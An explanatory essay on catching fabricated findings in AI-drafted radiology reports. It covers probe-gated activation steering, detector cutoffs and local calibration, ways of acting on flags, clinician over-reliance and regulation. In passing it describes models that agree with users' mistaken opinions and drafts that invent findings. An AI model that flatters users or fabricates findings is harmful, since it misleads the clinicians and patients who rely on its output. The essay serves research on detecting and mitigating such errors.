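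In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), constant steering corrected 39 of 300 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong, which lowered accuracy by eight percentage points. Steering only when a probe predicted a low chance of a correct answer removed most of the damage but did not improve accuracy. The researchers had trained the probe on the last token of each text, and it did not work properly on earlier tokens. With the standard cutoff, it triggered steering on 93% of them.

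*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a much better result. Its gate activated on only about 4% of ordinary questions. On difficult questions, steering corrected 551 of MedGemma-4B's answers and made 12 correct ones wrong, compared with 487 and 48 for Gemma-3-12B. These tests included sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. A sycophantic model may have had the right answer available, which is less likely when a model misreads an X-ray.

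The two results suggest that the gate needs as much testing as the steering direction. For reports, developers would have to train the gate on unfinished sentences, because it must act before the model writes a finding such as "effusion". ReXTrust and similar probes use the whole statement, so they would detect a fabrication too late to prevent it.

Side effects also need direct testing. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behavior affected others, for 67 behaviors in three language models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. Steering a model to remove comparisons may therefore still change what it reports about pneumothorax, even if the two directions look unrelated. The paper's forecasting method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behavior in 68–78%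 of cases, which could help developers decide what to test first.

Steering can also make a model more likely to leave a question unanswered. *Dr. No* (2026) does this for questions about images, using SAE features associated with answering or declining to answer. A model drafting a report could similarly leave out a doubtful statement instead of replacing it with another guess, although this would turn some fabricated findings into omissions.

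A probe can also guide the text without a steering direction. *SelfCue* (2026) uses a probe to list the abnormalities that a CT scan seems to show, then favors words that become more likely when the drafting model receives this list. If the list is empty, the system turns the guidance off, because it would otherwise push the model toward writing "no significant abnormality". In one pair of models, turning it off in these cases raised the GREEN score by 0.027. If the probe wrongly lists a finding, that finding could end up in the report.

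## Setting a threshold and acting on flags

A detector gives each statement a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which a statement is flagged. A lower cutoff catches more fabricated findings but raises more false alarms. AUROC doesn't help with this choice because it summarizes performance across all cutoffs.

### One detector at two cutoffs

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 reports with eight statements each, and 10% of the statements are fabricated. That makes 800 fabricated statements and 7,200 supported ones. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of supported statements that the detector passes.

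| | Low cutoff | High cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Fabrications flagged | 640 | 400 |
| False alarms | 1,440 | 360 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 53% |
| Flags per report | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Reports with a missed fabrication | 15% | 34% |

The last row assumes that fabrications and misses are spread randomly across the reports. With no detector, 57% of the reports would contain a fabrication.

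One detector could plausibly offer both settings. If its scores for fabricated and supported statements follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of about 0.88 would give results close to the figures in both columns. ReXTrust had an AUROC of 0.875. So even when a detector has a good AUROC, two out of three of its flags can be wrong, because supported statements, which can trigger false alarms, outnumber fabricated ones nine to one.

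### Weighing the errors by severity

Moving from the high cutoff to the low one catches 240 more fabrications and adds 1,080 false alarms, or 4.5 for each extra catch. The low cutoff is therefore better if missing a fabrication does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. This is easily true of an invented tension pneumothorax but not of an invented "single portable view of the chest."

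A system could use different cutoffs for different severity tiers. Suppose a quarter of the statements are clinically significant, and that the fabrication rate and the detector's performance are the same in both groups. Count a false alarm or a missed minor fabrication as one unit of harm, and a missed significant fabrication as 20:

| Rule | Flags | Significant fabrications missed | Minor fabrications missed | False alarms | Total harm |
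|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 200 | 600 | 0 | 4,600 |
| High cutoff for everything | 760 | 100 | 300 | 360 | 2,660 |
| Low cutoff for everything | 2,080 | 40 | 120 | 1,440 | 2,360 |
| Low for significant, high for minor | 1,090 | 40 | 300 | 630 | 1,730 |
| Low for significant, no flags for minor | 520 | 40 | 600 | 360 | 1,760 |

The last two rules do almost equally well, but the final one raises only half as many flags, about one for every two reports, so a radiologist would probably prefer it. The weights are invented, though, and clinicians would have to agree on real ones.

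Rules like these also depend on correct severity grades. In Hardy and colleagues' study, GPT-4o graded some significant statements too low, and the system would never flag such statements under the final rule. Detectors also perform better on some findings than on others. ReXTrust did much worse on pneumothorax than on pneumonia, so one cutoff can give very different sensitivities for the two.

### Calibrating on local data

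A probe's score can overstate the chance that a statement is fabricated if fabrications are rarer in the drafts than in the training data. Hardy and colleagues trained ReXTrust on roughly equal numbers of fabricated and supported statements. Suppose a probe's scores are accurate for that mix, so that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of fabrication, or odds of 9 to 1. In drafts where only one statement in ten is fabricated, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are therefore 9 × 1/9 = 1, or a 50% chance.

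The fabrication rate also differs between hospitals. If it were 5% in the worked example, the low cutoff would produce 320 correct flags and 1,520 false alarms, so only 17% of flags would be correct. Each hospital therefore needs to label some of its own drafts, preferably by having radiologists compare them with the X-rays, and check how often scores in each range correspond to fabrications there.

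Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use local labels to choose a cutoff with a statistical guarantee. The hospital first picks α, the highest acceptable share of documents with an unflagged hallucination. It then labels *n* documents and chooses the cutoff that produces the fewest flags while satisfying

(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *m* is the number of labelled documents in which the detector missed at least one hallucination. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next document will also contain a miss. With 100 documents and a target of 15%, the detector may miss something in at most 14 of them. With 20 documents it may do so in only two, so a small sample forces a stricter cutoff. In the worked example, the low cutoff is right at the 15% limit and the high cutoff is far above it.

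Bedi and colleagues tested the rule on summaries written from text. GPT-5-mini scored each sentence by comparing it with the source five times, but the rule can also be applied to a probe's scores. With a 15% target, the average share of documents with a missed hallucination ranged from 6% to 13% across five tasks, and the system flagged 8–24% of sentences. When the task was writing a radiology impression from the findings section, it flagged 24% of sentences, and the published rates imply that only about 22% of those flags were correct.

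The guarantee limits missed errors, but it doesn't make the flags useful. When a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, supplied the scores, the rule met its target on two tasks by flagging every sentence. The same could happen with a weak probe.

The guarantee is also an average over documents like those in the calibration set, so it could hold for a hospital as a whole but fail for its bedside X-rays. When Bedi and colleagues set the cutoff on short discharge documents and applied it to long ones, 17.5% of the long documents contained a missed hallucination, above the target. The share of sentences flagged also depends on which model writes the text. Replacing Llama-3.3-70B with Gemini 2.5 Pro and recalibrating raised that share from 14% to 38% in visit notes.

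A hospital that labels 100 reports like those in the example will have about 80 fabricated statements. If the detector flags 80% of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 70% and 87%. Perhaps five of the 80 statements would concern pneumothorax, which is too few to set a separate cutoff for that finding.

### Delete, regenerate, withhold or highlight

Deleting flagged statements automatically is the riskiest response. In the worked example, the low cutoff would delete 1,440 true statements along with the 640 fabrications. Even the high cutoff would delete nine true statements for every ten fabrications. If a deleted statement correctly reported a pneumothorax, the draft would read like a report on a patient without one. According to *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, omissions may be especially hard to notice because reviewers have to recognize that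 something is absent.

Deletion makes more sense when the record can prove a statement wrong. For example, if a simple lookup shows that a patient has never had an X-ray before, the system can safely remove "unchanged from the prior exam" without using a probe.

Regenerating a flagged statement keeps the draft complete, and it works if the model gets the finding right on a second attempt. But a model that consistently reports an effusion that isn't there may just reword the statement. Suppose the detector misses 20% of such wordings at random, and the system regenerates the statement until a version passes. The invented effusion then has a 67% chance of getting through within five attempts and reaching the radiologist without a flag. A system that regenerates text should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep the flag if the finding remains.

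Withholding the whole draft means that the radiologist writes the report without seeing the error, but it also discards a lot of good text. If a single flag were enough to withhold a draft, the system in the example would withhold 91% of drafts at the low cutoff and 55% at the high one. When Bedi and colleagues directly compared the two approaches, withholding rejected 28–84% of summaries to meet the same 15% target, depending on the task and the scoring rule, and many of these contained no hallucination. Withholding is probably best reserved for drafts with several serious flags.

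Highlighting leaves the text in place and lets the radiologist check it against the image. This is the best choice for most flags, because a false alarm takes some time to check but removes nothing. The danger is that a radiologist who gets used to the highlights may read the rest of the draft less carefully.

Suppose a radiologist who checks drafts without flags catches 70% of the 800 fabrications, leaving 240 in the final reports. Now add flags at the high cutoff, and assume the radiologist removes 95% of the 400 flagged fabrications. That leaves 20, plus whatever remains of the 400 that the detector missed:

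| Share of unflagged fabrications caught | Fabrications left in final reports |
|---|---|
| 70% (as careful as before) | 140 |
| 45% | 240 |
| 30% | 300 |

If the share falls below 45%, the flags do more harm than good, even though more than half of them are right. The low cutoff leaves only 160 fabrications unflagged, so attention can drop further before the flags do net harm. But it produces about two flags per report, most of them wrong, so radiologists may start to ignore them.

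### Speed and accuracy with AI drafts

The best evidence on how radiologists use AI drafts comes from systems without fabrication flags, and much of it concerns speed. In a comparison of 23,960 X-rays during live use at Northwestern Medicine in Illinois, average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds when radiologists used a drafting model, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency*. In a later Northwestern study of CT scans, efficiency rose by nearly a quarter, according to Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*. Radiologists in that study could choose whether to use the draft, so they may have used it more often for easier scans.

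Smaller tests show larger time savings. Five radiologists who read 758 chest X-rays averaged 19.8 seconds per X-ray with a draft and 34.2 without, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported that a CT report took about 13 minutes with a draft instead of 26. Faster reading helps only if radiologists still check the draft properly, and the researchers note that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

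The Northwestern researchers found no difference in accuracy between reports written with and without the model in a peer review of 800 X-ray studies. Radiologists later issued addenda (additions to a finished report) for 17 reports with the model and 16 without, according to *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy* (Freeman, 2025). This suggests the model has no large effect on accuracy, but 800 studies are too few to rule out a small one. With 400 in each group and an error rate of 5%, chance alone could produce a difference of three percentage points.

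A much larger comparison appeared in late November 2026. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a review of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, some of which radiologists had read with Aidoc's drafting software, First Read. Other radiologists then rated the reports without knowing which ones had used it:

| | With First Read | Without |
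|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed, chest X-ray | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Reviewer agreed, CT | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| Clinically significant discrepancy, chest X-ray | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Clinically significant discrepancy, CT | 2.4% | 4.4% |

Aidoc, which makes the product, advertises the last two rows as reductions of 31% and 45%, or 15 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 chest X-rays and 20 fewer per 1,000 CT scans. It released these preliminary results itself, apparently ahead of a full paper. The reductions would be a substantial benefit if the drafts caused them, but the comparison is only fair if similar radiologists read similar cases with and without the software. The overall discrepancy rate could also fall while fabrications rise, if the drafts prevent more missed findings than they add false ones.

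AI drafts may also help less experienced radiologists. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), experts compared reports by junior radiologists who edited drafts with reports by others who wrote their own. The average agreement score was 4.27 with the drafts and 4.09 without.

Most other evidence is weaker. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 peer-reviewed studies and rated none as having a low risk of bias. No two studies of the same outcome were similar enough to combine. In one brain MRI study, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but using it to draft the impression increased editing time.

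### When the draft is wrong

Average accuracy can hide over-reliance, because a reader who accepts everything will do well as long as most drafts are right. Researchers have to measure it on the cases where the AI is wrong.

In *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The system was simulated and the task was choosing a category, so the numbers may not carry over to editing a report. But a drafting model that is usually right could build trust in the same way.

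A standard disclaimer at the top of every draft would probably have little effect. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed incorrect AI advice on chest X-rays even when told that the system was unreliable.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 drafts and found one with a fabricated statement, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians edited that draft. Five removed the statement, and the least experienced left it in. A single error can't establish a pattern, but this one fits the mammography result, where experience helped but didn't solve the problem.

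### Tests of sentence-level warnings

No published study appears to have measured how clinicians respond to flags from a hidden-state probe. The closest evidence comes from studies of warnings produced in other ways.

Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians carry out 75 reviews of AI-written summaries, with flags shown in about half of the reviews. The clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of hallucinated sentences when flags were on and 47% when they were off. However, with flags on, they corrected 51% of the flagged hallucinations and 58% of the unflagged ones, so the flags don't seem to explain the improvement. The clinicians showed no sign of neglecting unflagged sentences, but the study was too small to rule that out or to establish whether flags help. All three clinicians were also co-authors of the paper.

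The system also marked important source sentences that seemed to be missing from the summary. The share of omissions identified by either the clinician or the system rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in review time. Much of that gain came from counting the system's marks, because the share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance.

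*RadCLARE* describes a warning system in routine hospital use. When a radiologist finalizes a report, the software highlights suspected language errors, such as a word confused with one that sounds similar, and suggests corrections. The rate of these errors fell after the hospital introduced the system in June 2023. The study had no parallel group without the software, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. A wrong word is also easier to confirm than an invented effusion, because the radiologist doesn't have to go back to the image.

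Acosta (2024) tested AI drafts of 20 chest CT reports with three radiologists. The drafts highlighted abnormal findings, whether or not they were correct. Radiologists used to that design could take a highlighted effusion as important rather than doubtful, so a fabrication flag needs its own color or label. Ideally, it would also link to the relevant part of the image.

A proper test of probe-based flags would show the same radiologists drafts with or without flags, assigned at random. The drafts would include fabrications that the probe misses and true findings that it flags. Researchers would count how many of each remain in the signed reports, because a change in total errors wouldn't show whether the flags had drawn attention away from the rest of the text.

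### Rules for drafting tools and later changes

In the US, drafting software that interprets images needs FDA marketing authorization before a company can sell it for clinical use. First Read does not have this authorization. Its Breakthrough Device Designation covers chest X-ray analysis for four life-threatening findings, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough status for AI radiology report drafting*. A detector built into a drafting product would probably count as part of the same device, because it changes what the radiologist sees.

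Detectors need regular updates, which the FDA can authorize in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For a detector, the plan might allow retraining on new labelled drafts or moving the cutoff within a set range, provided that sensitivity for emergency findings stays above a minimum. Replacing the drafting model would be a much larger change and might need a new review.

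*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) argues that the FDA has made managing hallucinations an obligation throughout a product's life, citing the agency's December 2024 guidance on change control plans and a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices. This somewhat overstates the legal position, because FDA guidance consists of recommendations and the second document was a draft. Managing hallucinations throughout a product's life is still sound practical advice, since a detector's error rates can change when the drafting model or the patients change.

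In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by an independent organization called a notified body. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a change to a high-risk system does not require a new assessment if the provider specified the change at the first one. The Act also requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing how the Act applies to medical devices, so vendors need to check the current rules.

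Local calibration has to fit within these rules. A hospital that moves the cutoff beyond the range the vendor tested is no longer using the product that the regulator or notified body assessed. Vendors could avoid this problem by including local calibration in the original application, with limits on the cutoff and a minimum number of labelled reports.
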